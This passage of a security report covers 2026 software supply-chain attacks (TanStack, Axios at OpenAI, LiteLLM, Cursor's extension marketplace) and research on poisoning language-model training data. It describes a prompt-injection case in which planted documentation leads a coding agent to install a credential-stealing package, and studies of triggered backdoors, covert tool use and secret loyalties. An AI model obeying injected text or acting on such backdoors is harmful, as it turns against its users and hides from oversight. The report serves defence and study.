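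Grafana's losses were fairly mild for a company whose software runs inside many other organisations. An attacker who wanted to alter the code quietly instead of demanding money for it might have done more damage with the same credential.

### Did the pipeline meet Build Level 3?

The TanStack attack was not a failure of Level 3, the standard's highest build level, because TanStack's pipeline did not meet that level. The specification requires a Level 3 platform to make it impossible for one build to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, and in this attack one build did so. Some news reports nevertheless described the malicious packages as having valid Level 3 attestations.

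The SLSA project points to two further violations. A Level 3 build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as its signing key, or influence the environment of a later build. The first violation is debatable, because TanStack had deliberately allowed the workflow to request an identity token. But breaking the rule about caches is enough on its own to disqualify the build from Level 3. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but the wording leaves little room for another conclusion.

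npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which covers tampering after the build. An attack during the build was outside what that level promises. People who saw a valid attestation and took it as evidence of a clean build were relying on a guarantee that nobody had given them.

Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by running their builds through a shared workflow that someone else wrote. This protects against a mistake in one project's workflow, but every project that uses the shared workflow depends on the people who control it.

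Level 3 would have blocked the contaminated cache, but it has no rule against TanStack's unsafe use of `pull_request_target`, which attackers can also exploit to steal publishing passwords. It also does not require the source code to be harmless. SLSA now has separate levels for source code, which record, for example, whether a second person reviewed a change, but these would have made no difference at TanStack because the attacker never changed the official source.

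An independent rebuild on another system would not have loaded the altered cache, so it would have exposed all 84 packages if they built reproducibly. SLSA also recommends an alarm for any package that appears during a failed workflow run. This alarm would have gone off within minutes and would be much easier to set up than independent rebuilds, but an attacker who kept the tests working could avoid it.

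### More malicious packages with valid provenance

Three weeks later, on 1 June, attackers published more than 30 infected npm packages under the name of Red Hat, a large Linux company. They had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches of the repository. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, by the security company BoostSecurity, notes that the packages had valid provenance and that the protection on the main branch never applied. Unlike at TanStack, npm could have refused the packages if it had accepted releases only from the main branch.

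GitHub closed the route through the cache later that month. Workflows that outsiders can start can still read the main project's cache but can no longer write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026).

In the next attack, on 28 August, someone published ten malicious versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, a programming tool with about 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) found that the project's release workflow started whenever anyone commented "npm publish" on a pull request. The workflow then fetched the pull request's code and ran its setup scripts with permission to request a publishing token, so the attacker did not need a cache. Two of the versions were trial runs without the main malicious file. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud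 npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

The first public warning came 18 minutes after the first malicious version. Less than a minute later, the attacker began publishing a second batch. All the malicious versions stayed on npm until about 23:11, roughly three hours after the attack began. Isolating builds from one another would have helped less here than at TanStack, because the project had set up its release workflow to run outsiders' code.

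In September, an attacker spent 105 minutes in the account of the maintainer of `dforge-mcp`, a small package. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker rewrote the release workflow to publish without supervision and added malicious code to the source, which the workflow then published. The attestation correctly named the attacker's change to the code. CloudSEK, the security company that analysed the attack, said that provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest".

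A rebuild would not have caught this attack, because the malicious code was in the official repository. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have worked, but the project had only one person.

#### Approving releases and blocking scripts

TanStack had complained that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases. Once a maintainer has approved a workflow, any code that runs inside it with the right permission can publish. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a safer option for projects that still use long-lived tokens. The automated workflow can only submit a new version, and a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication before npm releases it. An attacker who controls the workflow would then also need to deceive the maintainer or take over their second factor. The drawback is that a maintainer has to be available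 to inspect every release.

GitHub also planned changes to npm on the user's computer. Its *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), published in June, said that npm would stop running dependencies' setup scripts unless the user allows them. By default, npm would also stop fetching dependencies directly from source repositories, which is how the TanStack packages obtained the script that started the worm. SafeDep found that one of the August attacker's methods worked even for users who had switched off setup scripts, because npm treated it as a build step. Version 12 blocks that method too, but it would not have stopped the September malware, which ran only when someone started the program.

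### The October flaw in trusted publishing

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm recognised approved repositories. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number, which stays the same if the owner renames it, and the identity token contains that number. But npm checked only the repository's name until a project had published its first version through trusted publishing.

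Suppose a maintainer named Anna authorises the repository `anna/tool` to publish a package but never uses it for a release. She later changes her account name to `anna-dev`, which frees the old name. A stranger could then register `anna`, create a repository called `tool`, add a workflow file with the right name and publish new versions of Anna's package without stealing anything from her. npm would treat the stranger's repository as the one Anna had approved, and the malicious versions would come with valid attestations.

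Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. GitHub already blocked reuse of the names of some widely copied repositories, and Bloom says its count excludes those. The average exposed package has only several hundred downloads a month, but the TanStack worm showed how far an infection can spread from one maintainer's computer.

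Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a remedy on 2 October. An authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish. The first successful release ties the authorisation to the repository's permanent identity. npm also stopped accepting tokens from workflows started by a comment, as in the August attack. Zorz notes that GitHub did not make clear whether authorisations used before the change also received this protection. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

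### The mathematical assumption beneath the signatures

None of these attackers had to forge a signature. A forger would have to work out a private key from the matching public key, and all the defences above assume that nobody can do this in a reasonable time. That assumption is unproven and rests mainly on the fact that many able people have looked for a fast method and not found one.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows where the difficulty lies. The publisher chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get N. The public key consists of N and a number e. The private key is a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign a hash h, the publisher computes:

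s = h^d mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone can check the signature s, because s^e mod N gives h again.

With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, then d can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 20. The signature for the hash 4 is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4. This key is useless in practice, since anyone can factor 33 and calculate d. In a 2048-bit key, N has more than 600 digits, and no published method can factor it in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. Real systems also add safeguards when preparing the hash.

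AI systems have begun to test such assumptions. In early November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in the older 1024-bit form of RSA within weeks. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* describes one as a way around older protections for digital signatures; the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. The practical danger depends on how much computing power the bulk method needs and how many systems still accept 1024-bit keys.

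While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. They told the US government before publishing *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December, and say there is no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

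The companies have not named the algorithms or disclosed their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses allow attackers to forge signatures or only to read encrypted messages, or how expensive an attack would be. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break 2048-bit RSA, according to the news site Bloomingbit. It remains unclear whether they affect elliptic-curve signatures, which Sigstore normally uses and which depend on a different mathematical problem from RSA.

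Someone who could forge signatures in a widely used scheme could sign a malicious update on their own computer, and a customer's machine would accept it as the publisher's. They would not need to contaminate a cache or befriend a maintainer. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected, and both plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. Software publishers who want to follow will have to deliver the new verification software to their customers while the old signatures are still safe, because in many cases it will arrive in an update signed with the old algorithm.

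## AI developers' tools: packages, extensions and coding agents

Companies that train AI models also make desktop apps, websites and internal tools, and like other companies they build them from open-source packages. A malicious package can therefore reach an AI company even if its author has no interest in AI. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice had to replace the certificates that identify its apps, both times because of a compromised JavaScript library.

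### The Axios library and OpenAI's signing process

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over a developer's account and published two infected versions. According to CPO Magazine, these versions were available for three hours and installed a program that gave the attackers remote access to the user's computer. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean hacking group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), an article from the unrelated news site Axios.

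An automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. The workflow signed OpenAI's Mac apps, including the ChatGPT desktop app and the coding agent Codex. It had access to the company's signing certificate and to the material needed for notarization, Apple's check of an app before users install it. With both, an attacker could have made a fake ChatGPT app that a Mac would accept as genuine.

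OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, citing when the malicious code ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate, and the order of the steps. This suggests that the code ran too early to find the certificate, although OpenAI gives no exact times. The company hired an outside forensics firm and found no altered software or misuse of the certificate, but decided to treat it as stolen.

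Replacing the certificate took a month because once a developer revokes a certificate, macOS blocks new downloads and first launches of every app signed with it, including the genuine ones. OpenAI therefore arranged to block new notarizations under the old certificate, published newly signed apps, and gave users until 8 May to update. In the meantime, a fake app signed with the old certificate would have lacked notarization, so macOS would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning.

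OpenAI traced the incident to two settings. The workflow referred to an outside component by a *floating tag*, which the component's owner can move to different code. A commit hash would have identified one exact version. The workflow also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore new versions until they have been public for a chosen time. A one-day minimum would have blocked the infected versions of Axios, which were public for only three hours.

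### OpenAI's second exposure

OpenAI sped up its rollout of release delays and other controls, but had not finished when the TanStack worm infected two employees' computers in May. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that neither computer had the new settings, which would have prevented the download.

The worm searched for credentials in some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the worm had stolen a limited amount of credential material, and found no sign that anyone had used it. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and iPhone apps, so OpenAI replaced its certificates again, and Mac users had to install another update by 12 June.

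Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, someone with OpenAI's certificate would still have needed a way to get a fake app to users, because OpenAI's website and update system would have kept offering the real one. OpenAI warned users about installers from emails, advertisements and third-party download sites.

The new controls included software that checks where packages come from, but this would probably not have helped here because the TanStack packages had valid provenance. The release delay was more useful, since an outside researcher reported the packages within half an hour.

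### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use more than 100 AI models through one interface. It needs access keys for the services that run those models, so a computer with LiteLLM installed often holds keys from several AI companies. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

The March attack probably started with Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. On 19 March TeamPCP, the group suspected of the TanStack attack, used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to release a malicious version. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. Even projects that used the tag of an older version could therefore receive the malicious code.

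LiteLLM used Trivy to check its own software before release. According to the security company Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and a malicious version of the scanner stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the attack came through Trivy. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a message sent to a security mailing list the day after the upload, also qualifies the link to Trivy with "apparently".

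If Xygeni is right, the scanner had permission to publish, although it only needed to read LiteLLM's code.

The attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM's gateway program. In the second version they also added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files whenever it starts, so, as Integrity360 points out, the code ran with every Python program on the computer, even those that never used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and remote login keys, encrypted them, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that only looks like LiteLLM's.

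The source code on GitHub stayed clean. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were also safe because LiteLLM had fixed the exact versions of the packages inside. LiteLLM later checked its last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. Veria Labs, an outside company, reviewed the result.

Sources disagree about how long people could install the malicious versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them, while Xygeni says about five and a half hours, until PyPI deleted them. LiteLLM still warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package during the longer period that they might be affected, which was sensible because checking takes little effort.

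In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported that the March versions of LiteLLM may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although the article's title, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, states this as fact. Any exposed credentials were not necessarily used. Trend Micro found that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI systems, but that tools such as LiteLLM are valuable to attackers because they hold many keys in one place.

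### LiteLLM's forgotten key

After the March attack LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. The October attacker got around it with a key that the company had exposed in May and forgotten to cancel. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a settings file into a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. The company noticed, overwrote the file and made a list of keys to cancel, but never cancelled the master key.
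2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents there needed a GitHub token to propose changes to code, and LiteLLM had given them the token of the person who owned its entire GitHub organisation. The attacker copied it and gained control of every repository.
3. The attacker ran workflows that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. This change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
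5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it did not here because it treats this type of token as belonging to someone who has already passed two-factor authentication.

LiteLLM also had an unusually strong rule that a special account, usable only from one physical device in the office, had to approve each release. But the company had relaxed the rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could now release a new version. One attacker with two stolen tokens could therefore act as both engineers. The office device would have been much harder to imitate, though Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that rule as well.

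The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them. Docker users had been safe in March, but this time the attacker controlled the process that built the images.

Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). That is nearly 500 a minute while the package was on PyPI. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started.

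Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Security companies call it "LLMjacking" when criminals run AI models on someone else's account and leave the victim with the bill. When Martin wrote, on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, but LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

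### What coding agents add

LiteLLM's experimental platform gave its agents far more authority than they needed. Their job was to propose changes for people to review, but their token let them alter any repository and switch off its protections. Less extreme versions of this problem are common because a coding agent usually has the permissions of the person who starts it. If a developer can publish releases, an agent on the developer's computer probably can too.

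Agents can also follow instructions in the text they read. A compiler skips a program's comments, and a README file does nothing until a person reads it and decides to act. A language model, however, receives the user's request, the files it has opened and the output of its commands as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts come from the user. An attacker who can place text in that sequence may be able to redirect the agent. This technique is known as *prompt injection*.

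Suppose the developer of the backup program from the first section asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens the documentation of a compression library, where an attacker has added a sentence telling readers to install a helper package before running any tests. The agent installs the package, which steals the developer's passwords. The attacker only had to get that sentence past a reviewer, not any code. A person might have followed the same advice, but might also have wondered why a compression library needed a helper that nobody had heard of.

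Many projects contain a file of instructions that agents read at the start of each session. Users can also download *skills*, which are folders of written instructions for a particular task, often with scripts. For security purposes, these files are programs, and the people who write them are suppliers. But a maintainer who reads every line of a code change may only skim a page of formatting advice.

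Settings files are another risk, because some agents let a project or user list commands in them that run automatically, for example at the start of a session. A worm that added itself to such a list would survive the removal of the package that brought it in, because the agent would run it again the next time the developer started work. The LiteLLM malware used a `.pth` file in Python for much the same purpose.

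Agents also choose and install packages themselves, and may do so many times a day without anyone watching. An agent can get a package's name slightly wrong, and an attacker may have registered that name. The defences that work for people mostly work for agents too. For example, if a company's package manager ignores versions less than a day old, an agent without permission to change that setting has to wait too.

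### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

A coding agent's session records can also be a security risk, because they may include passwords and keys the agent came across while working. This is how an attacker got into Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents.

Cursor keeps records of some agent sessions, which it calls traces, and uses them to train models if the customer's settings allow it. It shared some of these traces with Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, through online storage. In October 2026 an attacker obtained Fireworks' key to that storage and copied the traces. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, says that a small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.

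The attacker used those credentials to enter several online services that Cursor relied on internally, and copied archived source code and customer support data. The stolen data included another credential, which gave access to the storage behind Cursor's extension marketplace.

The marketplace gets add-ons for the editor from a public registry called Open VSX and keeps copies in a cache. On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for using its coding agent, directly into the cache. They were never in the registry. A user who checked the name and publisher would have found nothing wrong, but an automatic comparison with the files on Open VSX should have exposed the change.

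The altered extension was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users received it, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. It sent the attacker details of the computer and added the attacker's key to the keys allowed to log in remotely. It then tried to switch on remote login and open a connection to the attacker's server. This last step needed administrator rights, which the editor does not normally have, so on most computers the attacker could not have logged in. But the extension also installed scripts that retried the connection about once a minute and kept running after the user removed the extension.

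The first notice, on the day of the attack, named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. The November update also listed 2.1.312, so a company that had searched only for 2.1.313 could have missed some infected machines.

The extension was a tool for using a coding agent, but its malicious part was ordinary program code that did not depend on prompt injection. An add-on for changing the editor's colours could have carried the same code. Coding agents mattered to the attack mainly because their session records contained credentials.

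### What simple precautions would have prevented

Three easy precautions recur in these cases: waiting before installing new versions, keeping valuable credentials away from other people's code, and not running the setup scripts that come with packages.

| Case | Time available | Effect of a one-day release delay | Effect of isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios at OpenAI | 3 hours | Would have prevented it | Separate signing would have kept the certificate out of reach |
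| TanStack at OpenAI | First report within half an hour | Would probably have prevented it | Keeping certificates out of source repositories would have limited the damage |
| LiteLLM, March | 40 minutes until quarantine | Would have protected users | A scanner without access to the publishing token could not have leaked it |
| LiteLLM, October | About 1 hour 45 minutes on PyPI | Would have protected users | A token with narrower permissions would have limited the attacker |
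| Claude Code extension in Cursor | 11 hours | Would have helped only if the editor had recognised the copies as new | Separate systems kept the attacker away from Cursor's own releases |

A release delay works only if someone else finds the problem first. Security companies can examine new packages without waiting for customers to install them. But some attacks come to light only when a user's computer behaves oddly, and if everyone waited a day, those attacks would come to light a day later. Delays also postpone urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions, which attackers may try to exploit.

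A short delay would not have helped against attacks such as the xz Utils backdoor and SUNBURST, which went unnoticed for weeks or months.

Release delays are also limited because they may apply only to versions that look new. In the Trivy compromise, the attackers moved existing tags to malicious code. A project that referred to the component by its commit hash would have kept the code it originally chose. Using a commit hash would also have dealt with the floating tag in OpenAI's workflow.

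Isolation is more work to set up, but it can limit the damage from attacks that nobody detects in time. Cursor released its editor from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never reached. This is the main reason the attack affected up to 5,000 users of one extension and not everyone who used the editor. OpenAI seems to have been partly lucky with Axios. Its workflow ran outside code in the same job that handled the certificate, and the order of the steps probably protected the certificate.

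Blocking setup scripts would probably have stopped the TanStack worm, but not the LiteLLM malware, which ran when Python started, or the tampered extension, which ran when the editor loaded it. Blocking scripts affects only code that runs before the developer uses the installed software, so malware in the software itself can still run.

### Theft and alteration

The documented harm in these cases is mostly the theft of credentials, along with some source code and customer data. The companies' accounts do not describe altered training runs or model weights at OpenAI or any other leading developer. OpenAI says it checked its published software after both incidents and found no unauthorised changes.

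The attackers came closest to models at Fireworks, which suffered two breaches in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second, criminals broke into a cloud provider, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there. They gained access to customers' datasets and other AI-related data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, adds that the data included unfinished model weights from a few customers. Both accounts say that data was copied, and neither reports that anyone changed it.

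In July, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models and datasets. The company said in a statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack from start to finish. The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials.

Money probably explains much of this pattern. A criminal can use or sell a stolen key to an AI service the same day, whereas altering a model takes longer and the altered model has no obvious buyer. A government might have other reasons to alter one. Stolen keys are also probably easier to detect. A company may notice that someone is using its key from an unfamiliar place or running up a bill, but a few changed examples in a large dataset might cause no visible problem for months.

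The storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks was read-only, so the attacker could use the stolen key to copy the traces but not to add or edit any. If the key had also allowed writing, the attacker could have planted examples in data that Cursor used to train its models.

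## Training data: small numbers of planted documents

An attacker can get text into a language model's training data without a stolen key, because developers collect most of the text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Data poisoning* means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour.

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by *fine-tuning* it on example conversations, and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a score for each. Outsiders can influence the data for all these stages, but pretraining is the most exposed.

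### Where the data comes from

Pretraining text comes mainly from web crawls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for the open training dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in two others. Developers use software to extract the main text of each page, remove duplicates, and discard pages that are in the wrong language or look like junk. These checks rely on the page's text and reveal little about who wrote it or why.

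Developers also use datasets that other people assembled. Some contain the data itself, but many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images. A published hash for each image would let users check that they got the same file as the person who made the list.

Companies often pay contractors to write or label examples for fine-tuning. They can inspect samples of the work, but they rely on the contractors' honesty and on the security of suppliers, some of which, like Fireworks, have had break-ins. Souly, Rando and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web.

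Finally, companies such as Cursor train models on users' ratings and session records, so they depend on users to rate answers honestly. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which poisoned ratings taught a model to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared.

A training set is therefore a kind of dependency, but nobody can read all of it. A model with 13 billion weights, small by current standards, might train on 260 billion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly 1,500 years to read them without a break. A software package also has a version number and a maintainer who can withdraw it, whereas a web page can change at any time and strangers may have written part of it. Deleting the page does not help once a model has trained on it, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

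### The 2023 study of web-scale datasets

Researchers had written hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do, but most assumed that an attacker could get it into a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways to get it in.

One way to plant data is to change content after a dataset has listed its address. LAION-400M lists the addresses of about 400 million images. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. People who download the dataset later get the new images with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost at most $60. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and even on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

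"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes a test of whether people still downloaded image datasets distributed as lists of web links. The researchers bought several expired domains that appeared in the lists, returned an error message to every image request, and kept a log. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

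The other way is to edit a page just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the copying process reaches an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. This process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though limits on editing and bans would probably have kept the real figure much lower.

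They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none.

#### What dataset builders changed

Six of the ten datasets in the study began to include SHA-256 hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular downloading tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

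Hash checks can also exclude many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A user who required matching hashes would have discarded about 62% of the images still available. As with software, a matching hash shows only that an image has not changed since someone listed it.

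The proposed remedies for Wikipedia were to copy articles in random order, or to hold back each snapshot and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

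Until 2025, researchers usually measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that a simple backdoor survived later training when 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. If an attack's success depends on this share, larger datasets give some protection, because an attacker has to plant more text to reach the same share.

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published evidence against this. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. To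 separate the effect of model size from that of data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the backdoor made the model write gibberish after it. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, or how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

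With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's training data was:

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × 13 billion) = 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

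A developer who defines the threat as a percentage of the training data would miss this attack. For example, a developer might worry only about attackers who control at least 0.001% of the data. For the 13-billion-weight model, that is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents of this length, six times as many as the attacker needs. If the next model trains on ten times as much text, the threshold rises to 15,500 documents, while the attacker may still need only 250. The larger dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant documents.

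It isn't clear why the number stays so constant. Larger models learn more from each example, which may roughly cancel out the dilution. Another possible reason is that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so training on that text does little to weaken the association.

Smaller tests also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In others, which fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

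#### What the study left open

Writing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not give the poisoned models the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Extra training on clean text did weaken the language-switching backdoor. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

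Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the dataset, and anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer. The attacker also has to act first, while the defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. This is true, but inspection helps only if the defender can recognise the poisoning.

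### Harder behaviours in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from an attacker's address. Their experiment also included the training that follows pretraining. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to train them to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

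The attack used two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's ordinary request. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests containing such a path, and in about half of single tries. With the rare characters, it did so at least once in 32 tries for 10.5% of requests, and in 1.8% of single tries. Without a trigger, the model almost never issued the command, and ordinary tests of ability showed nothing wrong.

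But 0.1% of that dataset is about 500,000 documents. Smaller numbers had much less effect, as these results for the rare-character trigger show:

| Model size and training text | Planted documents | Requests that produced the command at least once in 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million weights, 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 20.8% |
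| 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 1.4% |

With 250 documents the backdoor failed in every run, whichever trigger and model size Hu and colleagues tried.

This does not directly contradict the 2025 study, because the documents here were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, 250 of them contained only an eighth as much text as the study's 250. The 2,500 documents, with around 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison, and the backdoor they produced rarely worked. So 250 documents should not be taken as a general threshold for harmful behaviour. In the table, the same number of documents also had quite different effects, although each row comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same experiment varied a lot.

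Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to train a model to use a software tool covertly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers a much more ambitious attacker, who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty and uses it to seize power. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied a limited secret loyalty planted through fine-tuning. The backdoor appeared abruptly between 640 and 832 poisoned examples and worked every time by 896. An attacker would have to get these examples into a company's fine-tuning data, which is harder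 than publishing a web page.

Poisoned training data can also consist of false statements without any trigger. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

### What filtering catches

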